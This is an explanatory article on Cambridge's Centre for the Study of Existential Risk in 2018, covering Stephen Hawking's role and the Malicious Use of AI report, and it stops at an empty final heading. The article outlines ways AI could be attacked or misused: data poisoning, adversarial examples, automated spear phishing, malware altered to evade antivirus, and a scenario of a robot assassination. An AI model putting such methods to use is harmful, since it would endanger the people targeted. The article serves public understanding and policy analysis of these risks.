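# The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2018: the Malicious Use report, Stephen Hawking's death, and evidence to Parliament

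## The Centre and Stephen Hawking's part in it

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), part of the University of Cambridge, studies threats to civilisation and human survival. The philosopher Huw Price, the Astronomer Royal Martin Rees, and the programmer and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set it up in 2012. Stephen Hawking, a physicist at the same university, joined its advisory board and became its most famous supporter. In February 2018 the Centre and several partners published a widely discussed report on the malicious use of artificial intelligence (AI). Hawking died in March, and in April the Centre held its second international conference.

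### Founding, money and people

The Centre's origins go back to a taxi ride in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011. Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, recalled sharing the cab with Tallinn, who thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. Rees had already addressed the subject in his 2003 book *Our Final Hour*, which put the chance that civilisation would end this century as high as 50:50, as the South China Morning Post noted in an early article on the Centre.

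For three years the Centre barely existed as an organisation. When The Independent covered it in 2013, in *Stephen Hawking's on the team*, it was still "a loose coalition of scholars" with seed money from Tallinn. CSER reported that a large grant application to the European Research Council reached the final round but failed. The first postdoctoral researchers did not start until September 2015, and the full-time team then grew quickly to fourteen, according to CSER's *About us*.

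The Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for much of that growth. It awarded $2,744,668 for a project under Price's direction that ran from October 2015 to the end of September 2018, according to its *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then the Centre's executive director, told the foundation in an interview that the grant paid for five postdoctoral researchers and some of the time of senior Cambridge academics to advise them. Other funders then paid for specialists in synthetic biology, environmental tipping points and AI policy. Ó hÉigeartaigh had reason to praise the foundation in its own interview, but the dates support his description of its support as "absolutely central".

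The Centre divides its research into four areas. Three of them are sources of danger: biological risks, risks to the global environment, and AI. The fourth, the management of extreme technological risks, is the Templeton project's subject and applies to the other three. It covers methods for identifying and reducing dangers that have never occurred.

In 2016 the Centre launched a spin-off, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), with £10 million for ten years, Price as academic director, and partners at Oxford, Berkeley and Imperial College London. CFI studies only AI, including its benefits as well as its dangers. The two centres share researchers and run events together, and both now belong to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. The Centre's connection with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed, is older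 than CFI. FHI staff worked on the Centre's first grant application, one of them was the Centre's acting manager in 2013, and Bostrom later advised the Templeton project.

### Existential and global catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Ó hÉigeartaigh's example was an asteroid strike like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity would survive it. A new pandemic, released by accident or by terrorists, would be one. Price pointed out in his own interview for the foundation that such a pandemic might kill millions and still leave both the species and its civilisation standing. To reach an existential risk from biology, he thought, one has to imagine something worse, such as a virus that attacked every species of grass.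 (Wheat, rice and maize are all grasses.)

The word "permanent" in the definition is hard to apply. Ó hÉigeartaigh counted a nuclear war that people survived as existential if it left the planet in a state where they would struggle to rebuild. Price more loosely counted anything that set humanity back to the dark ages, regardless of how long the setback lasted. In practice the Centre has not needed to settle this. Price said that a sharp line between the existential and the "merely catastrophic" would cut across the fields in which researchers already work, so the Centre encourages them to treat the two together. As a result, much of its output concerns disasters that nobody expects to end the species.

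Price put the risk this century at somewhere between zero and ten per cent each for synthetic biology and AI, and added that he was a philosopher passing on what better-informed people had told him. Ó hÉigeartaigh gave no figure. He thought that the AI of about 2017 was not capable enough to threaten humanity, but that AI in twenty to fifty years might be very different.

### The work of 2018

The Centre reported to its management board twice during the year. In the first report, in May, it listed seventeen papers and a book over six months, along with three workshops, four public lectures and the April conference. It singled out three topics on which its publications had drawn press coverage and interest from policy-makers: environmental risk and governance, emerging issues in bioengineering, and the malicious use of AI.

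In its second report, in October, CSER (2018) listed twelve more papers, five workshops, two public lectures and a special issue of the journal *Futures* on research into catastrophic and existential risk. Many of the fifteen papers in that issue began as talks at the Centre's first conference, in 2016. The Centre also claimed some credit for the success of Rees's new book, *On the Future: Prospects for Humanity*, which the *Financial Times* and the *New Statesman*, among others, reviewed favourably.

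The October list itemises twelve papers, including three by the Centre's own researchers from the *Futures* special issue. Four of the twelve are about AI or close to it. Three of these are attempts to map intelligence or measure progress in AI, one of them by counting resources that benchmark scores leave out, such as data, computing time and human oversight. The fourth, by Price and Yang Liu, is about decision theory, the study of rational choice, and asks whether an agent can hold a meaningful degree of belief about what it will do while it is still deciding. The Centre lists this paper under issues relevant to advanced AI, though its abstract doesn't mention machines. The other eight cover subjects including biosecurity, geoengineering, the treatment of disaster victims in China and Japan, the environmental effects of high-yield farming, and the conditions under which scientists do creative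 work. No title in the whole special issue mentions AI, while supervolcanoes, ecosystem collapse and the norm against chemical weapons each have a paper.

The workshops leaned the other way. AI was on the agenda at all five:

- decision theory and the future of AI, in Munich;
- existential risk, foresight and AI, with the government of Singapore;
- cyber risks to nuclear weapons systems, in the light of advances in machine learning;
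- propaganda and information campaigns, with the Alan Turing Institute;
- what it means for an intelligence to be general, and how to evaluate progress towards it.

The two public lectures were about North Korea's nuclear policy and measuring natural capital, and the two new postdoctoral researchers came to work on foresight and biological risks. AI accounted for about a third of the papers in that half-year and a much larger share of the meetings. This is a crude measure, since a book chapter counts as much as a large field study of farming, but it shows that the Centre was not an AI institute, even in the year when its best-known publication was about AI.

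### What Hawking did for the Centre

Hawking died on 14 March 2018, aged 76. He had lived with motor neurone disease since he was a student. From 1979 to 2009 he held Cambridge's Lucasian chair of mathematics, once Isaac Newton's, and he remained a director of research at the university until his death. His most famous result, from 1974, was that black holes have a temperature and give off radiation.

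The Centre published a short tribute, *Note on Stephen Hawking* (2018), the same day. His colleagues thanked him for his support in establishing the Centre and getting it "off the ground between 2011 and 2015", and for continuing to serve on its scientific advisory board. They also praised his efforts to draw attention to climate change, AI, biodiversity loss and inequality. They did not explain what his support in establishing the Centre had involved.

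The Centre did not yet exist in 2011, and it had no researchers or Templeton grant until 2015. Hawking's help therefore came when the founders had little to show a university or a donor except the people who had agreed to join them. He was an adviser by 2013. In May 2014 he signed an article in The Independent, published as *Stephen Hawking*, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They argued that almost nobody was seriously studying the risks of advanced AI outside four non-profit institutes, and they named the Centre first. The Centre promptly publicised the piece as the work of its advisers, as did Cambridge's philosophy faculty. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark all sat on the Centre's advisory board, but the biographical notes printed under the article did not mention this.

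It is less clear what a seat on that board involved. When Russell and the ethicist Peter Singer joined, CSER welcomed them as "world-leading academic experts" and described their careers. Some advisers plainly shaped the research. Ó hÉigeartaigh credited the economist Partha Dasgupta and the zoologist William Sutherland with guiding the work on biodiversity, and Price, Tallinn and Russell with raising the problem of controlling very capable AI systems. Hawking was not among the people he named. *Stephen Hawking in Memoriam*, published by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit on whose board he also sat, is more personal and recalls that he sometimes answered emails faster than graduate students did. The Centre's tribute contains nothing so concrete. His seat was most likely largely honorary, though documents of this kind would not record a private word with a donor or a vice-chancellor.

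His name, by contrast, drew attention to the Centre from the start. Rees led the initiative in 2013, but the newspaper headline was about Hawking. The South China Morning Post took the calibre of the advisers as proof of how seriously people now regarded the subject, and listed Hawking first. A 2015 *Scientific American* article, which CSER reproduced as *Meet the Co-Founder of an Apocalypse Think Tank*, put him ahead of two of the three founders among the great minds who "contribute to the endeavor". This helped a new field that sounded to many people like science fiction. It is less clear whether it brought in money. The European Research Council turned the Centre down when Hawking was already an adviser, and the grant that eventually built the research team went to a project under Price. The University of Cambridge's *Professor Stephen Hawking 1942* (2018), a long obituary covering his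 books, his travels and the cosmology centre he founded, does not mention CSER.

### What he said about AI

Hawking's public case about AI changed little between 2014 and his death. In his speech opening CFI on 19 October 2016, printed in full in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, he said he saw "no deep difference" between what a brain can achieve and what a computer can. Computers could therefore, in theory, match human intelligence and then exceed it. A machine at that level could redesign itself faster and faster, while slow biological evolution would hold humans back. He reasoned this way in December 2014, when he told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He also argued that a more capable machine would be dangerous even if it bore nobody ill will. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence,"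 he wrote in answer to a reader's question in October 2015, which the World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* (2015) reprinted. He compared the danger to that of someone building a hydroelectric dam, who floods an anthill without hating ants.

The argument shows at most that such machines are possible and that their goals would matter a great deal. It does not show that they are near, and Hawking gave no date for them in the 2014 article or the speech. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also included a milder opinion from Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time". But Carpenter did not reject the reasoning, and he conceded that a machine cleverer than its makers might help, ignore or destroy them.

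The BBC remark was the bleakest thing Hawking said on the subject, and it doesn't represent his whole view. The article of May 2014 had already weighed the dangers against the possible end of war, disease and poverty. At CFI he said that powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity", and that nobody yet knew which. The dangers he listed there included autonomous weapons, economic disruption and "new ways for the few to oppress the many", all of which people could bring about with AI long before it developed a will of its own. He also recalled the 2014 call for more research and said he was glad that someone had been listening. He was still undecided in Lisbon in November 2017, where he said "We just don't know", as Detrick (2017) reported in *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty*.

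His last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, came out on 16 October 2018. According to Physics World, his family, friends and estate had completed it. Its chapter on AI reuses much that he had already said. In the extracts quoted by The Washington Times (2018), the AI with "a will of its own" comes from his CFI speech, and the line about malice and competence comes from his 2015 answers. The science writer Michael Brooks found the remarks on AI "curiously prosaic", in a review discussed in Mind Matters' *Stephen Hawking and the AI Apocalypse* (2018). The remarks were familiar by then, partly because Hawking had repeated them.

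Rees, one of the Centre's founders, had known Hawking since 1964. In *Stephen Hawking*, an affectionate appreciation, he wrote that a downside of Hawking's fame was the "exaggerated attention" his comments drew even on subjects where he had no special expertise, such as the dangers from intelligent machines. He added that Hawking sometimes took part in media events scripted by the promoters of causes about which he "may have been ambivalent", but named no such event. The BBC remark does not fit that description, since Hawking was answering a question about his own speech software and held the same position for years in front of very different audiences. Rees's point about expertise is harder to answer, and it also applies to the Centre, which had gained from that attention since its first headlines.

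## What the Malicious Use report argued

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which the Centre helped to publish three weeks before Hawking died, examined how criminals, terrorists and governments could turn AI against others within about five years, and what researchers and policy-makers should do beforehand. The AI it considered was much weaker than the machines in Hawking's best-known warnings, which would be more capable than people.

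### How the authors produced it

The work began with a workshop in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017, called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". FHI, the Centre and CFI organised it, and Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of the Centre chaired it. On the first day, specialists in cybersecurity, AI and robotics gave talks, then participants split into groups to work out scenarios and possible defences. A smaller group met on the second day and voted on which countermeasures looked useful and feasible. The participant list has 36 names, including Tallinn's. The Centre reported that the organisers had invited experts in counter-terrorism and law enforcement, but the list names no police force or government department as anyone's employer.

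Research and writing took about another year. The finished report had 26 authors from 14 institutions, according to *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (Cussins, 2018), a summary for the Future of Life Institute, which had paid for part of the work. Brundage and Avin were the lead authors. Seven authors came from FHI, four from the Centre and three from OpenAI, then a non-profit AI research company. Besides Avin, the Centre's authors were Ó hÉigeartaigh, Haydn Belfield and Simon Beard (who now publishes as SJ Beard). The Centre's website lists the report as a peer-reviewed paper, but the only review the report describes is sending a draft to the workshop's participants and some other experts.

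*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covers only deliberate harm, in which a person or organisation uses AI, or tampers with someone else's AI, to undermine the security of others. It considers only techniques that already existed, at least as early demonstrations, or were plausible within five years. It leaves out accidents, biased algorithms and mass unemployment, as well as the danger that competing developers neglect safety or that autonomous weapons escalate a conflict faster than anyone can stop it. It also leaves out almost all of existential risk, the Centre's namesake subject. The closest it comes is a passage in the conclusion about highly capable future systems to which anybody could add goals of their own.

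The publicity gave a looser timeframe than the report. The University of Cambridge's press announcement, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, referred to the coming decade, and in it Ó hÉigeartaigh said that the authors had imagined the next five to ten years.

### From six properties to three predictions

The argument starts from six properties of AI. One is that AI is dual use, meaning the same research or technology can serve both helpful and harmful ends. Software that finds security holes in programs is as useful to attackers as to defenders, and a drone that delivers parcels need not differ much from one that delivers explosives. Brundage and colleagues concluded that researchers may not be able to avoid harmful applications simply by staying away from harmful projects.

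AI systems are also often efficient and scalable. The report called a system efficient if, once trained, it could do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable if more computing power or more copies of the system would let it do the task many more times. Face recognition is both, since one trained system can watch many cameras for much less than it would cost to pay people to watch them.

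The report described four other properties of AI. Some systems outperform every human at their task, as chess and Go programs do. AI can let people act at a distance, which helps them stay anonymous and means they don't have to see their victims. New methods spread quickly, because researchers publish their papers and often their code, and others reproduce many algorithms within days or weeks. AI systems also have weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. An attacker can plant misleading examples in the data a system learns from, which is called data poisoning. An attacker can also change a few pixels in an image of a stop sign so that a self-driving car's software misidentifies it, though a human would notice nothing wrong. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example.

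By 2018 researchers had demonstrated most of this, including the attacks on image recognition. There was less evidence for the claim about distance. The Malicious Use report pointed out that military drone operators, who still have to observe their targets, often develop post-traumatic stress, and it reasoned that more people might be willing to attack if AI removed them further from the act. But the operators' stress shows only that killing from afar can still disturb the killer. It doesn't show how many would-be attackers are deterred by having to see a victim.

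From the six properties the authors derived three changes:

- Existing threats would expand. Cheap tools that spread easily let more people attack, let them attack more often, and make it worth attacking victims who were not worth the trouble before.
- New threats would appear. Some would come from abilities that no human has, such as choosing the flight path of every drone in a large swarm. Others would come from flaws in the AI that defenders themselves install. If one central system steers a whole fleet of vehicles, a single successful attack could make them all fail together.
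- The typical attack would change in character. It would be more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace, and more likely to exploit a weakness in an AI system.

These predictions follow fairly directly if one grants the properties. The Malicious Use report also stated a condition, that nobody develops adequate defences in the meantime. The condition is sensible, but it makes the predictions hard to test, because an absence of attacks could mean either that the defences worked or that the predictions were wrong.

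### The arithmetic of tailored fraud

The Malicious Use report's main example was phishing, in which an attacker poses as someone trustworthy to get money or information. Most phishing campaigns send the same message to huge numbers of people, and very few respond. Spear phishing tailors each message to its target and works far more often, but someone has to research the target and write the message. Computerworld estimated that the writing alone takes five to ten minutes.

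The economic reasoning comes from Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). Herley distinguished attacks that take almost the same effort however many people they target from attacks that take effort for each target. Attackers who use the second kind reach far fewer people, so they have to find victims who are worth more than average.

A simple calculation shows the effect of automation. If a message costs *c* to produce and succeeds with probability *p*, the attacker spends *c/p* per victim on average, and profits only if the average victim yields more than that. The figures below are invented for illustration and assume a budget of $1,000.

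| Method | Cost per message | Messages | Success rate | Victims | Cost per victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical messages | $0.001 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 | $10 |
| Tailored by hand | $2 | 500 | 10% | 50 | $20 |
| Tailored by machine | $0.02 | 50,000 | 10% | 5,000 | $0.20 |

Tailoring by hand makes a message a thousand times as likely to succeed but two thousand times as expensive, so the attacker has to choose between reaching many people and convincing a few. Automation lets the attacker do both. At 20 cents a victim, almost anyone becomes worth a personal message, including people with too little money to have interested a skilled fraudster before. The machine also doesn't need to write as well as a person. Even if only 1% of its messages succeeded, each victim would cost $2, a fifth of the cost with identical messages. In the University of Cambridge announcement, Brundage likewise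 warned of abilities that are "subhuman but nevertheless much more scalable than human labour".

As evidence that the last row was realistic, the Malicious Use report relied on a 2016 experiment by Seymour and Tully, two researchers at the security company ZeroFOX. *Weaponizing data science for social engineering* describes their program, which chose Twitter users, wrote each of them a message and posted it with a link. In tests on 90 users, between 30% and 66% clicked the link. Seymour and Tully compared this with 5–14% for mass phishing campaigns and 45% for a large manual one.

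The experiment showed that a program could carry out the whole process without a person, which is the most important step in the argument. The success rates are weaker evidence because the sample was small, the program selected people who looked likely to respond, and the figures for other campaigns came from other studies. The rates also counted clicks rather than completed frauds. If a human criminal still has to talk each victim into paying, labour again limits the scale. Brundage and colleagues foresaw that criminals might automate those conversations too, but only as one of their scenarios.

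### Computers, drones and politics

The Malicious Use report then applied the argument to digital, physical and political security, and illustrated each with short fictional scenarios. It said these were not definitive forecasts and that some might turn out to be technically impossible within five years.

In one of the digital scenarios, a woman manages a security robot that its maker has guaranteed to be unhackable. An AI system identifies her interest in model trains from her online profile, and she sees an advertisement for a model train sale near her home. She asks for the brochure, which carries malicious software. When she next logs in to the robot, the attackers get her password without having to break the robot's own defences.

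Security researchers had already built several of the tools needed for AI-based attacks. Two of the report's authors, Hyrum Anderson and Bobby Filar of the security company Endgame, had helped to train a program to alter malicious files so that antivirus software would miss them. But all the public examples were experiments by researchers, and its authors knew of no documented AI-based attack by criminals. The report cited a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected AI attacks within a year. In a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, programs attacked one another and defended themselves without human help, but the winner then did poorly against human experts.

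The physical scenario is an assassination. A cleaning robot enters the garage of a finance ministry and joins the ministry's own robots, which are of the same make. It sweeps corridors until it recognises the minister, then approaches and detonates a hidden bomb. The police trace the robot to a shop, where the buyer paid cash. The scenario combines several of the six properties, because the murderer uses an ordinary commercial product, is far from the scene and remains anonymous.

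On physical attacks, the Malicious Use report could point to real violence, since Islamic State and Hamas had already used drones, though without automation. Software for detecting faces, planning routes and coordinating swarms was freely available, but the report cited no attack that had combined these tools. It still predicted that attackers would gain on defenders in the near term, because nets, lasers and radar are expensive and can protect an airport but not every crowded street. It also argued that rules for a few manufacturers could reach most consumer drones, since one company, DJI, had about 70% of the world market. Two months after publication, Brundage sounded more cautious about physical attacks. He told Y Combinator (2018), an American start-up investor, on its podcast that they are often harder and scale less well, because the attacker has to buy actual robots.

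In the political scenario, the attacker is a state. A man angry about crime and corruption writes long complaints online, orders materials for a protest sign and buys some smoke bombs for a speech in a park. The next day a police officer comes to his workplace because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him. When he objects, the officer replies that the system is 99.9% accurate. The Malicious Use report does not explain the irony, which is that a system that wrongly flags one harmless person in a thousand would flag about 50,000 in a country of 50 million.

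On surveillance, the Malicious Use report again argues from cost. Governments could already collect data on most citizens, but many authoritarian ones could not afford to use it well, and AI makes that cheaper. The report is less certain about propaganda. It notes that automated accounts seemed to have tried to sway opinion in the Syrian civil war and the 2016 American election, and that nobody knew how well they had succeeded. In late 2017, while the report was still being written, face-swapping software led to a wave of fake pornography, soon known as deepfakes, and a passage about it was added. The report also notes that good forgeries would help people deny genuine recordings.

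The idea of malicious use is hard to apply in the political domain. The Malicious Use report defined it loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, but a government that arrests protesters would say it was protecting society. Such a government would also be a strange partner for the cooperation between researchers and policy-makers that the report recommended. The report conceded that keeping authoritarian governments from making full use of AI looked even harder than protecting public debate in democracies, and most of its remedies were for democracies.

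### Recommendations and publication norms

Participants at the workshop had worried that officials who do not understand the technology would write bad rules, and that researchers who feared bad rules, or damage to their field's reputation, would avoid the subject and leave the officials uninformed. Two of the report's four recommendations are meant to prevent this. One is that policy-makers should work closely with technical researchers and should not impede research unless the benefits justify it. The other is that researchers should take dual use seriously when they decide what to work on, and should warn the people concerned when they can foresee a harmful application. The remaining two recommendations are for the AI community to adopt good practice from fields with longer experience of dual use, such as computer security, and to bring more people into the discussion, from ethicists and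 businesses to the general public.

Few readers would object to any of this, partly because it is so general. The authors said that they preferred to point out areas for investigation rather than make detailed proposals that might not work. They named four such areas:

- learning from cybersecurity, for example through red teaming (asking experts to attack a system in order to find its faults), mathematical proof that a system behaves as intended, and private reporting of flaws before publication;
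- different degrees of openness in research;
- a culture of responsibility, through education, ethical standards and protection for whistleblowers;
- technical and legal remedies, including privacy protection, AI-based defences for public use, and monitoring of resources such as computing hardware.

The ideas about openness were the most contentious because they went against the habits of the field. They concerned publication norms, the rules or customs about which results, code and models to release, when, and to whom. In 2018 machine-learning researchers published most of their work, often with code. The Malicious Use report discussed whether they should sometimes delay or withhold a finding for security reasons. Computer security researchers who find a flaw in important software already wait to publish it until the makers have had a chance to repair it.

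*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* treated openness as a matter of degree. A laboratory can release anything from a vague description of what it has achieved, to pseudocode (an outline of the program's steps), to source code, a trained model and tutorials. The more it releases, the less skill others need to copy the work. The report gave software that can mimic a particular person's voice as an example of something that might be too risky to publish in full.

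The Malicious Use report suggested several ways to limit misuse. Researchers could assess the risks of a result before they publish it. A company could let customers use a system remotely without giving them the underlying code, which would allow the company to limit how fast they use it and forbid abuse in its terms of service. Laboratories could share their most dangerous results only with organisations that meet agreed standards of security and ethics.

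The Malicious Use report raised many of the objections itself. Secrecy slows research and shuts out honest users. Companies might cite safety when their real motive is to keep an advantage over competitors. Remote access gives great power to whoever runs the service, and some workshop participants thought such concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI. Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct a system by studying its answers. The report also warned against copying the export controls that governments once placed on cryptography, which, like AI, consists of algorithms with a wide range of legitimate uses.

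For these reasons they presented the mechanisms as questions for research. OpenAI's announcement of the report, *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), went a little further, listing pre-publication risk assessment and selective sharing among "potential solutions".

A harder problem is that the same authors had argued that AI spreads fast and that its spread would be difficult to limit. They admitted that well-funded attackers could steal code by espionage, but argued that restrictions, together with better security and greater awareness, could still reduce the risk from less capable attackers. This is plausible, though they had little evidence from AI itself. The nearest example was the attempt by Reddit and other websites to suppress deepfakes, which they thought had probably slowed the spread of the technique among less sophisticated users.

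### Whether attackers or defenders gain

The Malicious Use report predicted that malicious use of AI would increase as AI use did, much as criminals had taken up electricity and computer networks. It did not predict whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run. It analysed a "medium term" starting about five years after publication, when both sides would use AI widely but still need people.

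Several things favour defence. The properties of AI that make attacks cheap also make defences cheap. Google, for example, can train one spam filter on all its users' mail and protect them all with it. Software companies can use AI to find holes in their own products before attackers do. Many easy improvements had yet to be made. The Malicious Use report argued that defenders were likely to win where the solution is visible, needs little new coordination and suits the interests of those who would have to pay for it.

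The Malicious Use report judged that it would be much harder to protect people from manipulation than to protect computers from intrusion, because human credulity can't be patched the way software can. If attacks stay hard to trace, attackers will go unpunished, and constant low-level attacks could wear away trust within and between countries. Any balance between attack and defence would probably be short-lived, because both technology and policy keep changing.

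The answer also depends on who is defending. Governments and large corporations have the most to lose and can pay for protection. Small firms, poor states and private individuals mostly cannot, and would have to rely on the safeguards that large technology companies build into their products, which would give those companies even more data and power. This part of the analysis holds up well even without a forecast of the overall balance, because it rests on economic incentives that security researchers had long studied.

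Brundage later told Y Combinator that the workshop had asked experts for their "best guesses", and he recommended some humility about prediction. The authors disagreed among themselves on many points and thought only experience would settle much of the disagreement, but they still wanted people to act at once. Immediate action is easy to accept for red teaming and the private reporting of flaws, which are worth doing whichever side gains, but harder to accept for limits on publication, which slow down honest researchers even if the attacks never come.

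## How the report was received and how its forecasts have fared

### Headlines and briefings

The Malicious Use report drew wide press coverage, much of it about the most frightening examples. The BBC's *AI ripe for exploitation, experts warn* began with drones turned into missiles, fake videos and automated hacking. It presented Avin's examples as ways AI could turn "rogue", although each involved a human attacker, such as someone who buys a drone and trains it to recognise one person's face. Vanian's (2018) *4 Things Everyone Should Fear About Artificial Intelligence and the Future*, in Fortune, explained that the authors were not worried about robots taking over the world. Simonite's (2018) *Why Artificial Intelligence Researchers Should Be More Paranoid*, in Wired, called the list of misuses "sometimes lurid".

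The alarmed tone of the press coverage was already present in the University of Cambridge's announcement, which described the authors as "sounding the alarm". The announcement carried a picture of a military Reaper drone in Afghanistan, although the authors worried more about cheap drones that anyone can buy.

Some specialists shared the concern. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist, told the World Economic Forum (2018) that he expected political leaders to use AI-driven social media to manipulate their own citizens as well as rival states. Ó hÉigeartaigh said in an interview for Vision's *Artificial Intelligence* that comments on the report had been very positive and that all the authors had been invited to speak.

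Avin did much of this speaking for the Centre. CSER reported that by October 2018 he had presented the findings to the UK Cabinet Office, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States and the Dutch embassy. He had also spoken at a workshop on machine learning and nuclear risk at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and contributed to an ethics framework for AI start-ups by Digital Catapult, a government-funded innovation centre. CSER did not say what any of these audiences did afterwards.

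CSER made a stronger claim about its work with the European Union. Belfield and Avin commented on draft ethics guidelines by the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI and drew attention to the Malicious Use report's recommendations. In its 2019 report to its board, CSER wrote that this "helped influence the EU's Ethics Guidelines, affecting behaviour across Europe". Their comments may have influenced the text, since the expert group's checklist for assessing AI systems discusses cases where limited publication is preferable. But the expert group could have found that idea elsewhere, and CSER gave no evidence that behaviour had changed. CSER was more careful about its advice to a United Nations panel, saying that the advice "may influence" policy-makers.

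In *How to respond to the potential malicious uses of artificial intelligence?*, an article that the Centre put on its website in September 2019, Belfield listed other "promising developments" since the Malicious Use report came out. They included a call by the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, for peer reviewers to consider the impact of research, and OpenAI's decision to hold back a language model. He did not claim that the report had caused either.

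### Alarm without probabilities

In *What's missing from the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report?* (2018), the technology analyst Jon Collins complained that the report had not assessed risk at all. He argued that risk is probability multiplied by impact, and that the report called many things "plausible" without saying how likely they were. He called it a "non-scientific work in progress". He also noticed that three of its four recommendations would give AI-related research more priority and perhaps more money, which he described as "a standard tactic for academics as much as for consulting firms".

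Brundage and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They presented their scenarios as illustrations, and argued that disagreement among experts "should not paralyse us from taking precautionary action today". That is a fair defence of acting, but Collins was right that it doesn't help a government decide whether to spend its money on countering fraud or robot-delivered bombs. The lack of probabilities also means that nobody can score the forecasts properly. One can only check whether events went in the predicted direction, and did so within about five years.

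Kenan Malik, a columnist for the Observer, welcomed the attention to existing technology but thought the report exaggerated what was new about it. In *The Need for an Intelligent Debate About Artificial Intelligence*, Malik (2018) argued that if a cleaning robot can blow itself up beside a minister, so can a person, and that the real failure is that nobody checked the building for explosives. He added that terrorists had done more harm by driving cars into crowds than with the advanced weapons that governments feared, and that Photoshop had existed for thirty years and had made people more sceptical of photographs. He blamed fake news on a fragmented society in which people accept whatever fits their view of the world.

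The robot differs from a human bomber in one way, because its owner can stay away and remain anonymous. In her favourable summary for the Future of Life Institute, Cussins thought the scenario was useful because it suggested registering robots, which might have given the police a name. Malik's answer still works for a ministry, where a search at the door would stop both the robot and a human bomber, but not for a busy street. The two sides were closer on fake video than the column implied. Brundage and colleagues had written that propaganda does not require AI, and that the technology for authenticating recordings was still ahead of the technology for forging them. They disagreed with Malik mainly about whether public scepticism would keep up.

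Malik also objected to the proposal to limit some findings to a few people and institutions, which he thought might lead to a dystopia of its own. Futurism's *Making AI More Secret Could Prevent Us From Making It Better* argued that restrictions would not keep AI from criminals, that companies already hid so much that researchers struggled to replicate one another's results, and that outsiders who could inspect an algorithm might find its biases and security holes. The magazine preferred an expert board that would test AI systems before release, as regulators test drugs.

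Much of this criticism did not apply to what Brundage and colleagues had proposed. They had suggested risk assessments for areas of special concern, such as AI for hacking, and not for software that helps decide who gets a job. They had also asked anyone who withheld research to explain why in public, citing biologists' debate over experiments that make organisms more dangerous as a model. The objection that restrictions would not stop criminals was harder to answer, because in 2018 there was almost no experience of restricting AI. Even among the critics, Futurism conceded that researchers should think twice before publishing everything, and Collins was pleased to see the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that helped to produce the Malicious Use report, admit that openness was not always best.

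### GPT-2 as a test of withholding

A year later, in February 2019, OpenAI, another of the partners, announced GPT-2, a language model that continued whatever text a user typed. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable, according to OpenAI's *Better language models*. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. In what it called a "publication experiment", it therefore published a technical paper and a much smaller version but withheld the full model, the training code and the data.

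The critics included a former partner, the EFF, whose chief computer scientist, Peter Eckersley, co-wrote the Malicious Use report with 25 others. The EFF left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-2 but thought its release strategy "could have been much better", and warned that hinting at dangers without backing up the claim also carried risks. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on the website of the teaching group fast.ai, quoted the Malicious Use report's recommendations with approval. Its author did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model, but concentrated on the case for release because that side had so far received little careful thought.

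OpenAI later released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, each larger than the last, while its own staff and outside partners studied the risks. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman and colleagues (2019) wrote that the purpose was to gain time between releases to weigh risks against benefits. Brundage and colleagues had proposed something similar in the Malicious Use report, with risks assessed before publication and chosen partners given early access. Solaiman's abstract does not mention the report, but the two works shared authors, including Brundage, who had moved to OpenAI. This overlap makes it hard to tell how much OpenAI took from the report and how much its staff had contributed to it.

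About six months into the experiment, OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions it had released, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI's partners had found that people could consider the model's text as credible as New York Times articles. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* concluded that staged release and sharing with partners were likely to be "a key foundation of responsible publication in AI".

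OpenAI's experiment with staged release can't support so strong a claim. If nobody misused the smaller models, the caution may have worked or it may have been unnecessary. OpenAI also knew of five other groups that had already replicated the full model, so withholding it delayed access by months at most, as critics of restriction would have predicted. But some of those groups chose a staged release themselves, with no obligation to OpenAI, and their choice is the best evidence that a publication norm was beginning to form.

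A staged release also fails if the model leaks. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which Solaiman wrote after leaving OpenAI, gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability AI first offered it only through a hosted service in 2022, but its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, leaked 12 days later. Solaiman estimates that serious research into a model's effects on society takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

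### Fraud and hacking

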